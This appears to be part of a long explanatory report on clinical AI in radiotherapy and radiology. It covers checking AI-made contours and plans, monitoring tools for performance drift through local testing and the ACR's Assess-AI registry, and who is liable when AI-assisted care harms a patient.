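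Another abstract in ESTRO's 2026 book gives some of that evidence, comparing AI contours of structures such as the brainstem and spinal cord with the versions clinicians had adjusted during 33 months of routine use. For most structures, fewer than 2% of contours fell outside strict limits on how far the two versions could differ. For the pharyngeal constrictors, thin muscles used in swallowing, the figure was about 20%. The abstract attributes this mainly to the difficulty of correcting such thin structures by hand, and the average dose hardly differed.

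This suggests that clinicians' edits rarely changed the dose much. It is weaker evidence that the contours were right, because the clinicians started from the AI's version. If the software drew the spinal cord 3 mm out of place and nobody noticed, the AI's contour and the clinician's would match exactly. To count missed errors, researchers would need to plant errors on purpose or compare the contours with a second set drawn by people who had not seen the AI's.

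Time savings are less certain for target volumes. *Contouring in transition*, a 2025 survey of radiation oncologists and medical physicists in German-speaking countries, found that 56.1% had software that could outline targets. Only 40% of those who used it said it saved them time, but 92% of all respondents considered auto-contouring helpful. Most UK cancer centres with contouring tools reported a lighter workload, but that result covers all contouring, not just targets. Dobson, Thomas and Guerro Urbano (2026), who work at a London cancer centre, say published evidence on efficiency in the NHS remains limited.

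The 2026 review *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* cautions that studies of time savings do not show that every automatic contour is suitable for treatment without an expert's check.

### Checking a plan that AI has made

Some software now helps the planner choose the beam settings. In knowledge-based planning, a model trained on earlier plans predicts how far the dose to each organ could be reduced in a patient with similar anatomy. The software then uses the predicted doses as targets.

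Many clinics already use tools of this kind, according to *AIGRT*, a spring 2026 ASTROnews article by Carlos Cardenas and Mark Waddle, who chair the AI task force of the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO). Research systems automate more of the work. The *Position Statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Radiation Oncology* (2024), from Ireland's National Cancer Control Programme (NCCP), cites a system for rectal cancer that outlined the target and organs, predicted the dose and produced plans that compared favourably with ordinary practice.

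A plan is harder to judge by eye than a contour. A reviewer can compare an outline of the bladder with the bladder on the scan, but the scan does not show what the best plan would look like. Staff therefore check the plan against the prescription and the department's dose limits. The oncologist checks whether the target gets enough dose, whether any spot gets too much, and how much nearby organs receive. A physicist usually confirms that an independent calculation gives the same dose and that the machine can deliver the plan. For complex treatments, staff may also measure the beams before the patient's first session.

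Much of this depends on the dose–volume histogram, a graph of how much of each outlined structure receives at least a given dose. In the sphere example, the histogram for the AI's target would show 95 cm³ properly covered and omit the other 5 cm³. A reviewer could find the gap only by looking at the dose on the scan, where the untreated part of the tumour might be visible.

A plan can also meet every limit and still be worse than another plan that nobody tried. A model trained on a department's old plans will tend to repeat their compromises. Cardenas and Waddle expect future systems to run many rounds of planning and offer the clinician a shortlist. The oncologist could then choose, but only among the plans the software selected. If a patient would accept more risk to the bowel in return for less to the bladder, the plan that suits them may not be on the list.

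They argue that the safety of such systems depends largely on what a department allows the software to change, what it requires the software to record and what a person must explicitly approve. If these rules are poorly set, the software could worsen automation bias and leave staff less skilled.

AI can also help with the checking. The NCCP cites tools that predict which complex plans will fail beam measurements, so physicists can concentrate on those. These measurements don't catch contouring errors, since a machine can deliver a plan perfectly even if the contour it is based on is in the wrong place.

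Jia, Rong and colleagues, in *NRG oncology assessment of artificial intelligence for automatic treatment planning*, see potential for AI to improve the quality of plans in clinical trials. But trials need an extra check because they often define organs or targets in their own way. The Royal College of Radiologists tells local teams to confirm that the trial protocol permits auto-contouring, and to edit the contours to match the protocol's definitions.

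### Approving a new plan while the patient waits

In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff repeat much of this work at each session while the patient lies on the treatment table. *Workflow Considerations for Implementing a Cone-Beam CT-Guided Adaptive Radiation Therapy Program* describes the steps for one system. Staff take a cone-beam CT, a scan made by the treatment machine, and the software helps outline the day's anatomy and produces a new plan. Staff then choose a plan and carry out quality assurance before treatment.

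The person approving the contours checks the target and nearby organs first because there is no time to perfect every outline. They then compare the new plan with the original plan applied to the day's anatomy and choose the better one. Staff can't measure the beams in the usual way while the patient is in the machine, so they generally rely on an independent dose calculation. The patient may move or the bladder may fill during this process, and a slow, careful review makes that more likely. The contours can then be less accurate by the time treatment starts, so staff may need another image before switching on the beam.

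In the system described in *Workflow Considerations*, staff cannot adjust the planning goals by hand once optimisation has begun, so the department prepares a template in advance for each type of treatment. If the template gives the rectum too little priority, staff may have to accept the resulting plan or fall back on the original one.

The Royal College of Radiologists says that appropriately trained staff must be available, but does not list who must be present. It also says that the recommendations for initial planning apply online, so someone entitled to approve contours has to review them before treatment. That could be an oncologist at the console, or a radiographer or physicist to whom the department has delegated the task. The college adds that a contouring tool used online needs training on images from the treatment machine as well as planning scans, since the two can look quite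 different.

If staff already at the console edited contours and chose plans, an oncologist would not have to attend every session. *Safety and Efficiency Analysis of Operational Decision-Making* (2024), a study of online adaptive treatment, says that these staff would need more training in both tasks. It also recommends teaching them to recognise the cognitive biases it found, and says that training will not be enough without changes to the technology and the organisation.

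An oncologist who covers for a colleague may not know why the original target has an unusual shape. *Adaptive radiation therapy physician guidelines* recommends a written handover with instructions for redrawing the contours, rules for when to replan, and guidance on managing movement such as breathing. With that information, the covering doctor is less likely to mistake a deliberate boundary for an error and change it.

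Most patients don't get a new plan every day, but staff still take images to position them. Cardenas and Waddle describe a start-up, AcuityRT, whose software would compare each day's cone-beam CT with the planning scan and move likely errors to the front of the oncologist's queue. Like other triage tools, it could leave errors it misses at the back of the queue.

### Ireland, the United States and Europe

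The Irish programme's first recommendation is that every use of AI in radiotherapy must have human oversight, with the clinical team keeping ultimate responsibility for treatment decisions. This is less strict than the English condition, because the NCCP accepts a human on the loop as one form of oversight and says that having a person involved in every decision "may not always be practical or desirable". Where oversight is limited, it wants more extensive testing and stricter governance. It also wants hospitals to test tools on local data and introduce them gradually, starting with simpler ones such as auto-contouring before using tools that advise on treatment.

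ASTRO holds that AI should augment physicians' judgement, not replace it. In comments to the US health department in February, ASTRO (2026) also called for physicians to lead the introduction of AI and for specialty societies to lead on accreditation. Its most detailed advice, a white paper on testing and monitoring, was still forthcoming when Cardenas and Waddle described it in spring 2026. ASTRO acknowledges on its *AI and Data Standards* page that governance is lagging behind tools already in clinics. The society has a separate white paper on adaptive treatment, *Quality and Safety Considerations for Adaptive Radiation Therapy* (2024).

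ESTRO and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) issued a technical guideline, *A joint ESTRO and AAPM guideline for development, clinical validation* (Hurkmans, Bibault and colleagues, 2024). It contains 19 statements on AI in radiotherapy, each either recommended or highly recommended, and covers contouring, planning, adaptive treatment and software updates. Under the guideline, developers should report their work in enough detail for others to verify it.

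Both societies are wary of relying on a manufacturer's own tests. A report from AAPM (2025) guides physicists in independently validating "black box" systems, whose inner workings the manufacturer does not disclose. The report concerns treatment equipment, but the same problem arises with contouring software when a company sells a model without disclosing whose scans it was trained on. At its 2026 congress, ESTRO held a session called *Commissioning the precommissioned*, which extended the principle of independent validation to AI tools as well and called for validation in proportion to the risk.

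A large teaching hospital may have the physicists to do this. Cardenas and Waddle point out that many American practices don't have them and cannot check every claim a manufacturer makes. They don't think such practices should avoid AI, but they want shared testing standards and more openness from manufacturers about training data, limitations and updates. Until these are in place, a small clinic will depend more on the person who reviews each patient's contours, and that person may know less about where the software tends to fail.

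## How is an AI tool monitored once it is in use?

A specialist who checks every output can catch an AI tool's individual mistakes, but will rarely notice that mistakes are becoming more common. Suppose a hospital scans 100 patients with bleeding inside the skull each year, and its AI tool used to miss 10 of these cases but now misses 15. If 20 radiologists share the scans equally, each will see about one extra miss every four years.

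A change in a tool's accuracy over time is called performance drift. The Royal College of Radiologists lists changes in the local population, new imaging equipment and software updates among its causes. A department has to combine results from many patients to detect drift, and post-deployment monitoring is meant to do this. The colleges' joint statement of 2024, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, calls for such monitoring and adds that it is needed more if a tool works autonomously or keeps learning while in use.

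### Testing before general use

To tell whether a tool has got worse, a department needs to know its initial performance, which local acceptance testing measures. The ACR wants the standards that local experts set beforehand to suit the practice's own patients and types of scan. A children's hospital, for example, might set a separate minimum standard for infants.

Rare conditions make the test harder. If 1% of head scans show bleeding, 1,000 consecutive scans will contain only about ten bleeds, too few to measure how many the tool misses. The department can add known cases from its archive, but the share of correct flags will then be higher in the test than in practice. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026) say in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* that a condition is often rarer at a hospital than in the data behind the tool's FDA clearance. Radiologists should therefore expect a larger share of flags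 to be false alarms than the manufacturer's figures suggest.

*Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for introducing AI in radiology, adds a step between deployment and surveillance in which the department assesses the tool's value. An accurate tool can fail this assessment if, for instance, it flags only bleeds that radiologists would have found just as quickly without it.

The test results go into the department's inventory of tools. The ACR also wants each entry to include the rules for which scans are sent to the tool, its monitoring data, and contact details for the manufacturer and the clinician who requested the tool. PACS-AI, an open platform for running imaging AI in hospitals, enforces part of this automatically. According to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), no model can reach clinicians' screens without a label that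 gives its intended use, its accuracy overall and by subgroup, its known failures, and the date of its last revalidation.

### Who watches the tool

The ACR says that once a tool is in general use, practices should use performance reports to confirm that it works as expected. They should also periodically review complications and adverse events that AI may have contributed to, as part of their existing peer review. If a tool performs badly, the governance group oversees its withdrawal. The ACR does not say how often the reports should appear or how bad the results must be before a practice withdraws the tool. Each department therefore has to write its own rule for when to stop using a tool, such as switching it off for investigation if it misses two large bleeds in a month.

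The department is responsible for most of this monitoring because no individual sees enough cases. In the ACR's division of roles, data scientists help to design the tests and automate the monitoring, computing staff maintain the data connections, and physicists may check that the scanners produce the kind of images the tool needs. Individual specialists have to know the tool's limits, keep up their training and report the faults they notice. Correcting an AI error protects that patient, but the department won't know about the error unless the radiologist reports it.

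In PACS-AI, readers can rate any output as they review it, and a negative rating opens a set of questions about the reason. This makes reporting easier, but readers can only report the errors they notice.

### What override rates can show

The ACR says only that practices "may" track overrides, in which a specialist rejects or changes the AI's result, to identify users who need more training and tools that are performing poorly. In radiotherapy, the equivalent is tracking how much staff edit the AI's contours.

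Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If one radiologist rejects 20% of a tool's flags and a colleague with similar patients rejects 8%, either could be right, and someone has to look at the rejected cases to find out.

A low override rate can mislead when most scans are negative, as the study of pulmonary embolism by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues shows. While the AI was in use, radiologists agreed with 84.1% of its positive results and 97.2% of its negative ones. If radiologists found an embolism on 12% of scans, which is close to the average radiologist's rate of diagnosis in the study, they would have found about 120 in every 1,000 scans, including about 25 on scans that the AI had called negative. The AI would have missed about one embolism in five, even though radiologists overruled fewer than 3% of its negative results.

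Trends can mislead too. By the second year, the share of the AI's flagged embolisms that the same radiologists accepted had risen from 70% to 88%. A department that counted every accepted flag as correct would conclude that the tool had become more accurate, even if the software had not changed.

### The ACR's Assess-AI registry

A single department has few cases and no other department to compare its results with, so the ACR runs Assess-AI, a registry that collects AI results from many sites. It published the registry's technical framework in its journal in 2026. The ACR's summary of that paper lists twelve uses that the registry supports, including bleeding inside the skull, pulmonary embolism, neck fractures and misplaced tubes, but not radiotherapy contouring or report drafting.

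A site first installs ACR Connect, free software that runs on its own servers or in a private cloud and links to the hospital's image archive and reporting system. According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the site then submits four kinds of data:

- the AI's result
- the text of the radiologist's report
- the patient's demographic details, such as age and sex
- information about the scan, including the equipment, protocol and software version

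The site must remove identifying information before submitting the data, except for the date of the scan.

The registry converts different manufacturers' results into a common format. Radiologists' reports are free text, so the registry sends each one to a large language model with a question, such as whether the radiologist reports intracranial haemorrhage, and the model returns "positive" or "negative". The case is concordant if this answer matches the imaging tool's result and discordant if it does not.

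Each month, the site gets an updated dashboard for each tool. The *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic, 2025) describes a chart that compares the site's concordance rate with the national rate and its 95% confidence interval. Sites can also compare themselves with facilities of a similar type or in the same region, but they cannot see another organisation's figures.

Staff can then match each discordant case to the patient inside the hospital's own network, where another ACR program, the Forensics App, shows the scan, the report and the AI's output together. A reviewer works out why the report and the AI's output differ and can send feedback to the registry.

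The chart's confidence interval shows how precise the registry's estimate of the national average is, not how much well-run hospitals differ from one another. The interval narrows as more scans enter the registry, and a hospital may fall outside it simply because its patients are harder to diagnose.

The overall concordance rate also barely changes when a tool starts missing more cases of a rare disease. Suppose 1% of scans show bleeding, and a tool flags 90% of those scans and clears 95% of the others. If every report is right, concordance will be 94.95%. If the tool deteriorates until it finds only half the bleeds, concordance will fall only to 94.55%. A department should therefore separately count the cases where the report is positive but the AI's result is negative.

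### When the AI has influenced the report

The American College of Radiology calls the answers extracted from reports "surrogate ground truth", because a language model infers them and may get them wrong. Even a small error rate matters when the finding is rare. If 1% of 10,000 scans showed a bleed and the model misread 1% of all the reports, it would give about 100 wrong answers, as many as there were bleeds.

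Researchers can reduce these errors by using several models. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes a study of a triage tool for brain haemorrhage in which a group of language models read each report and at least four had to agree. Radiologists then examined every case in which the consensus differed from the tool's result.

The AI may also influence the reports that the department later uses to judge it, because radiologists can often see its result when they dictate, as they could in that study. This problem is more difficult and would remain even if the language models read every report perfectly.

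Suppose 100 scans show bleeding and the AI flags 90 of them. If the radiologists find the other ten themselves, their reports will record 100 bleeds, and the tool's measured sensitivity will be 90%, which is correct. If they trust the tool too much and overlook six of those ten, their reports will record only 94 bleeds, and the measured sensitivity will rise to about 96% even though the tool performed no better.

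Reports also leave out findings. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) compared labels extracted from chest X-ray reports with experts' readings of 2,160 of the same X-rays. The labels identified only 1.7% of the enlarged hearts the experts saw. In about 95% of the misses, the report did not mention whether the heart was enlarged.

Radiologists are much less likely to leave a brain haemorrhage out of a report than a long-standing enlarged heart, so such omissions should matter less for the urgent findings in Assess-AI. But the registry also covers pleural effusion, for which agreement in the X-ray study was only modest (kappa 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

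A department can check a tool more independently by asking a radiologist to reread a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's result, though the sample has to be large if the finding is rare. Running a new tool in the background, as Huang and colleagues did at Northwestern, also produces reports that the AI could not have influenced. Later scans and tissue samples also provide evidence, but they may take months to arrive, and many patients never have them.

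### How many scans it takes to detect a decline

Even if the department knew the right answer for every scan, chance would limit what it could learn. At 1% prevalence, 10,000 scans contain 100 bleeds. Suppose the tool finds 90 of them, so that its measured sensitivity, *p*, is 0.90. The approximate 95% confidence interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of bleeds, not the number of scans. The square root is 0.03, so the interval runs from about 84% to 96%. If the tool's true sensitivity fell to 85%, it would find about 85 of the next 100 bleeds. That result is inside the interval, so the drop could easily be mistaken for chance. A hospital that does 200 head scans a week would need almost a year to collect each batch of 10,000 scans.

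Suppose the hospital investigates whenever the tool finds fewer than 84 of 100 bleeds. If the true sensitivity stays at 90%, this rule will cause a false alarm in only about one batch in 50. But if sensitivity falls to 85%, it will detect the fall in only about one batch in three. The hospital would need about 315 bleeds, or roughly 31,500 scans, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and collecting them would take three years. Even that assumes the hospital knew the original 90% exactly.

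| Bleeds in the sample | Scans needed at 1% prevalence | 95% interval if the tool finds 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 84% to 96% |
| 400 | 40,000 | 87% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 88% to 92% |

False alarms are much easier to track than missed bleeds, because 9,900 of the 10,000 scans show no bleeding. If a new scanner tripled the number of false flags, the department would probably notice within weeks, even without checking which flags were right. A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% would be harder to notice, because it removes only five flags from 10,000 scans.

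Accuracy is even harder to measure in subgroups. If a tenth of the patients with bleeding are children, a year's scans will include only ten children with bleeding. If the tool finds nine of the ten bleeds, its true sensitivity in children could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. PACS-AI continuously recalculates each model's accuracy by age, sex, and race or ethnicity, which is sensible, but one hospital will seldom have enough cases of a rare finding to tell whether a gap between groups is real.

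If twenty such hospitals combined their data, they would have 2,000 bleeds a year, enough to detect a fall of five percentage points that affected them all. However, a fault on one hospital's scanner might not show up in the average. Small departments may learn more by examining each missed bleed than by calculating a percentage. If four of the five latest misses came from the same scanner, staff would know to check that scanner first.

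### Software updates and new scanners

Many changes happen on a known date, so the department can test for their effects straight away. Coombs and colleagues say that temporary changes in performance are most likely after a scanner upgrade or a new version of the model. In one of their hypothetical examples, concordance dips after a scanner software upgrade. Staff find the link by sorting the results by scanner and software version, then discuss possible adjustments with the AI's manufacturer.

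A change in medical definitions can also affect a tool. This may have happened to Bertelli and colleagues' prostate MRI models when they were applied to data scored with a newer version of the scoring system. A department that adopts a new scoring system should therefore retest its tools, even if neither the software nor the scanner has changed.

To test an update, the department can keep a set of local scans with known answers and run both the old and new versions on it. Using the same scans rules out differences between patients as the reason for any difference in results. The comparison can also show whether the new version misses different cases, even if its overall sensitivity is unchanged. Suppose each version finds 180 of 200 bleeds, but the new one misses 12 that the old one found and finds 12 that the old one missed. Radiologists who have learned the old version's weaknesses may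 now be looking for the wrong errors.

The department can do this only if it knows about the update. The ACR says manufacturers should notify customers before deploying a new version and supply notes on what has changed. In the UK, members of the Royal College of Radiologists are concerned about unannounced or poorly explained updates. The college wants the MHRA to review significant changes before the updated tool returns to use.

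Regulators may also approve some changes in advance. Under a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA already uses, a manufacturer can make certain types of change without a new application each time. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body set up by the MHRA, has recommended wider use of these plans. They should let manufacturers fix faults sooner. But a hospital still has to retest a new version, because advance approval does not establish how it performs on that hospital's scanners.

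### The work involved

In its January 2026 position, the Royal College of Radiologists says that 37% of UK radiology departments reported more work because of AI, while 56% reported no effect on workload. These figures come from its 2024 census and cover every effect of AI, so they don't show how much of the extra work was monitoring. The college also says that each new tool needs its own monitoring system, which adds to the pressure on clinicians.

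A department that used ten AI tools and reviewed 20 discordant cases a month for each, at five minutes a case, would spend about 17 hours a month on review. Radiologists would have to do some of that work in time they could otherwise spend reading scans.

Assess-AI's fees are fairly modest by comparison, ranging from $1,500 for a practice with up to five radiologists and five locations to $12,500 for the largest organisations, plus $500 for those new to the ACR's registries. Even so, take-up was slow at first. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that 22 health systems had joined the ACR's recognition scheme for AI, whose criteria include contributing to the registry. Only four systems were fully live in Assess-AI, though dozens more were preparing to join.

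### A national system for the UK

The Royal College of Radiologists wants the UK to build a single national system for monitoring AI tools in the NHS. The system would give clinicians a simple way to flag errors and would collect performance data directly from hospitals where needed. It would quickly alert departments to problems found locally or elsewhere.

The college argues that this would reduce the burden on clinicians and help small companies, which may struggle to pay for the monitoring that the law requires of manufacturers. It would also ease the worry that companies are assessing their own products. The college admits that the project would be difficult and need piloting at varied sites. It suggests limiting the system to AI medical devices. This would leave out unregulated tools, such as a language model set up by the hospital itself, although the ACR thinks these need extra oversight.

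The National Commission has since considered how the UK should monitor AI, and received 761 responses to its call for evidence. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, says that respondents broadly agreed that continuous monitoring is needed and supported a national system for reporting AI incidents. The MHRA already runs the Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients can report problems with medicines and devices. But Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* says that many clinicians did not know the scheme covered AI devices.

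The Commission published its final report on 10 September 2026, according to *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) by HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* says recommendation 18 calls for clear and, where appropriate, standardised ways to report and share information about a tool's performance and safety. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reports that the proposals also include a power to remove approval from products that stop working effectively.

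Recommendation 18 partly meets what the Royal College of Radiologists wants, but it does not require a single system, so several organisations could run separate systems with the same reporting form. Incident reports alone would also miss much of the problem, because clinicians can report only the errors they notice, and a gradual decline in a tool's performance shows up only in routine data from large numbers of scans.

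The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) says that this does not immediately change the law, but that stronger monitoring of products already on the market is one of the MHRA's ten priorities for the next year. For now, a UK department that suspects a tool is getting worse can report it through the Yellow Card scheme, but must gather most of the evidence itself.

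## Who answers for harm when an AI output was wrong?

If a mistake involving AI harms a patient, the patient can complain to the medical board, sue the doctor or hospital for negligence, or claim against the company that made the tool. A board can restrict or remove the doctor's licence, but it does not compensate the patient. In a negligence claim, the court decides whether the care was good enough and whether any failing caused the injury. If the claim is against the maker, the court considers whether the product was defective. A board may take no action over a single lapse even if a court orders the hospital to pay a large sum for it.

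### What medical boards expect of doctors

The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) works with the national board that registers Australian doctors. Its *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, last reviewed in August 2024, makes practitioners responsible for safe care whatever technology they use. They must apply human judgement to any AI output, even if the device regulator has approved the tool, so a radiologist who missed a fracture could not defend the miss by pointing to the software's approval. Ahpra also tells practitioners to ask their insurer if they are unsure whether their indemnity covers the AI they use.

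RANZCR's members in New Zealand have similar duties. The Medical Council of New Zealand, in its *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care*, holds doctors responsible for all their clinical decisions and expects them to be satisfied that a tool is safe and suitable for the particular patient.

In the UK, the General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* also holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. The council expects developers, employers and doctors who create, test or update a tool to remain responsible for that work once the tool is in use. A radiologist who ran a department's acceptance test might therefore have to answer for a careless test as well as for their own readings. Doctors must also report incidents in which software puts someone at risk, so failing to report a near miss could breach the council's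 standards.

In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards adopted guidance in 2024 that holds doctors ultimately responsible for their use of AI and expects them to be able to justify following its advice. The guidance does not bind the states. A radiologist who has noted in the report why they rejected an AI flag will find it easier to explain that decision to a state board.

The UK's General Medical Council has received few complaints about doctors' use of AI so far. HSJ (2026), a trade journal for the health service, reports eight in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. The council closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated the other two, one of which was still open in July. These figures cover all specialties, and they may not yet reflect missed cancers, which can take years to come to light.

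### Claims against the doctor and the hospital

To win a negligence case, a patient must show that the mistake caused the injury, even if the mistake was obvious. If a radiologist missed a tumour that had already spread too far to treat, finding it might not have changed the outcome.

Radiologists are most exposed to malpractice claims over diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years. In that analysis, 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Payments in radiology cases between 2010 and 2025 averaged $344,197.

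In its parameter, the ACR states that practices and their qualified end-users "ultimately bear responsibility and liability" for the care those users give under the practice's oversight. The practice therefore shares responsibility for a wrong report with the radiologist who signed it. The ACR also expects the practice to ensure that only licensed and credentialed people use the tools. However, courts decide who is liable under state law, and the ACR's statement does not release the manufacturer from liability.

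In England, the NHS normally pays for negligence by its employees through schemes run by NHS Resolution, which published guidance on how AI affects indemnity and liability in September 2026. Doctors in private practice need their own cover. Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, advises caution about any contract in which a doctor agrees to indemnify an AI supplier, because the doctor could have to pay for the supplier's mistake.

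In January 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists said there was little case law on healthcare AI that fails to perform as expected, and that its members regularly raised liability as a major concern. Under the proposals it listed, the manufacturer would share the cost with the hospital trust or the government, or bear it alone when a tool works autonomously. Sharing with the trust would give both parties a reason to test the tool properly. Sharing with the government would protect patients if a small company went bankrupt, but might weaken the company's incentive to prevent errors. The college did not choose between the proposals. It wants the National Commission to lead a national deliberation and look at other countries' approaches.

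Gowling WLG reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents in every group that answered the call for evidence from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare considered the legal framework insufficient or said it had significant gaps. Commissioners agreed that unclear liability was a significant barrier to adoption, according to the *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*.

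The Commission's final report in September proposed what HTN, a health technology news site, describes as a shared-responsibility model. It asked the Department of Health and Social Care to work with other bodies so that patients can get redress when their care falls short. Mondaq reports that the Commission also wants contracts to clearly state the responsibilities of the manufacturer and the healthcare provider. Clear contracts would help the two parties divide liability between themselves afterwards, but a patient suing for negligence would still have to prove who fell below the standard of care.

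### Claims against the maker

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, explicitly covers software, including AI systems and cloud-based programs. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

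Under the new directive, the patient has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed cancer would not normally prove a defect, because even a tool that works as described misses some. The patient would have a stronger claim if an update had cut the tool's sensitivity from a stated 90% to 70% and the company had not noticed.

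Patients would struggle to prove such a fault from outside the company. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, notes that opaque systems make it hard to establish what caused an error. The directive therefore lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the patient shows that this is likely. The company can then rebut the presumption by proving otherwise.

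The company also remains liable for defects caused by updates it controls. But a hospital that substantially modifies a tool without the manufacturer's involvement, for example by retraining it on its own scans, could itself become liable as a manufacturer.

A company cannot reduce what it owes an injured patient by arguing that the radiologist should have caught the error. It may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital later, under national law. The directive leaves claims against doctors and hospitals to each country. *Liability in AI-driven healthcare* (2026), by the National Ethics Councils of Portugal, Spain and Italy, sets out a separate liability model for each of these three countries.

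The directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, does not clearly cover downloaded software. In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. FDA clearance through the 510(k) process, the usual route for AI devices, generally does not block a claim, because in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Supreme Court distinguished finding a device equivalent to an older one from finding it safe.

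### The radiologist overrules a correct flag

Suppose an AI tool flags bleeding on a head CT, but the radiologist dismisses the flag as a false alarm and reports no bleeding, so the patient receives a clot-dissolving drug and suffers brain damage. The patient has little claim against the tool's maker, because the tool was right. The dispute is therefore about whether a competent radiologist could reasonably have rejected the flag.

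Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how ordinary people might judge such a radiologist in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical cases in which a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned each juror to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist used AI, what the AI found and whether the juror was told the AI's error rates.

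Bernstein's team followed this with *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had rejected. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result, and reached the same wrong conclusion each time. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met their duty of care.

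The table gives the results for the brain bleed in both experiments.

| Year | What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Radiologist missed the bleed, with no mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| 2025 | AI missed it too | 50% |
| 2025 | AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| 2025 | AI found it | Nearly 75% |
| 2026 | AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% |
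| 2026 | AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan twice | 52.9% |

Jurors' support for the radiologist was nearly 20 percentage points lower when the radiologist overruled a correct AI flag than when they missed the same bleed without AI. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result raised support by roughly the same amount, although the patient was no better off. Jurors may have seen the first reading as proof that the radiologist had formed their own opinion. A department that wants this protection needs software that records the first reading before showing the AI's result.

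Jurors know the AI was right in the case before them, but the radiologist had to decide without knowing that. In the hypothetical outpatient clinic, a radiologist would have to reject eleven false alarms for every bleed the AI correctly flags. Bernstein argues that people tend to think AI "gets everything perfect" and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it does not. A lawyer defending the radiologist would therefore want to present the tool's false alarm rate as evidence, preferably from the department's own monitoring.

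Fear of being sued may affect patients long before any trial. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey, 21 of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely said they worried about their legal position when they overrode AI. Radiologists who protect themselves by accepting doubtful flags will send more patients for unnecessary scans, and may also delay treatment for a patient with a blocked artery, because a false report of bleeding would rule out the drug that patient needs.

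The participants read short written cases and did not hear opposing expert witnesses or argue with other jurors. The follow-up cannot predict the results of real trials (AJMC, 2026). The percentages also matter less in England, where a judge normally decides medical negligence claims without a jury. Bernstein says in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that public perceptions of AI are changing quickly.

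### The AI and the radiologist both miss the lesion

If the AI misses a bleed and the radiologist agrees with its negative result, the patient may have a claim against both the hospital and the maker. The radiologist cannot use the AI's result as an excuse, since the colleges expect radiologists to read the images themselves. They have a better defence if the bleed was so faint that many competent radiologists would have missed it. The AI's failure to find the bleed is weak evidence that they would have, because software can miss things that are obvious to a person.

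The mock jurors gave the radiologist little credit for the AI's agreement, as the gap between 56% without AI and 50% with it is small. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025), a summary of the experiment, attributes the rise in perceived liability to a positive AI result. An AI that misses the lesion therefore seems to give the radiologist little protection without increasing perceived liability.

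Support for the patient fell to about a third when jurors learned the tool's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. If a tool clears 900 scans and one of them shows bleeding, the rate is 1 in 900. Jurors may have reasoned that even good software misses some bleeds, so this one must have been hard to see. But the rate measures performance across many scans, not how visible this patient's bleed was. A court would learn more by having several radiologists read the scan among others, without telling them which one led to the claim. The follow-up tested only cases in which the AI was right, so whether reading twice would help here is unknown.

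### When an oncologist follows or rejects AI advice

Oncologists are more likely to receive a treatment recommendation from AI than a mark on a scan. The closest experiments concern chemotherapy, not radiotherapy plans. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who accepted or rejected AI advice and whose patient was then harmed.

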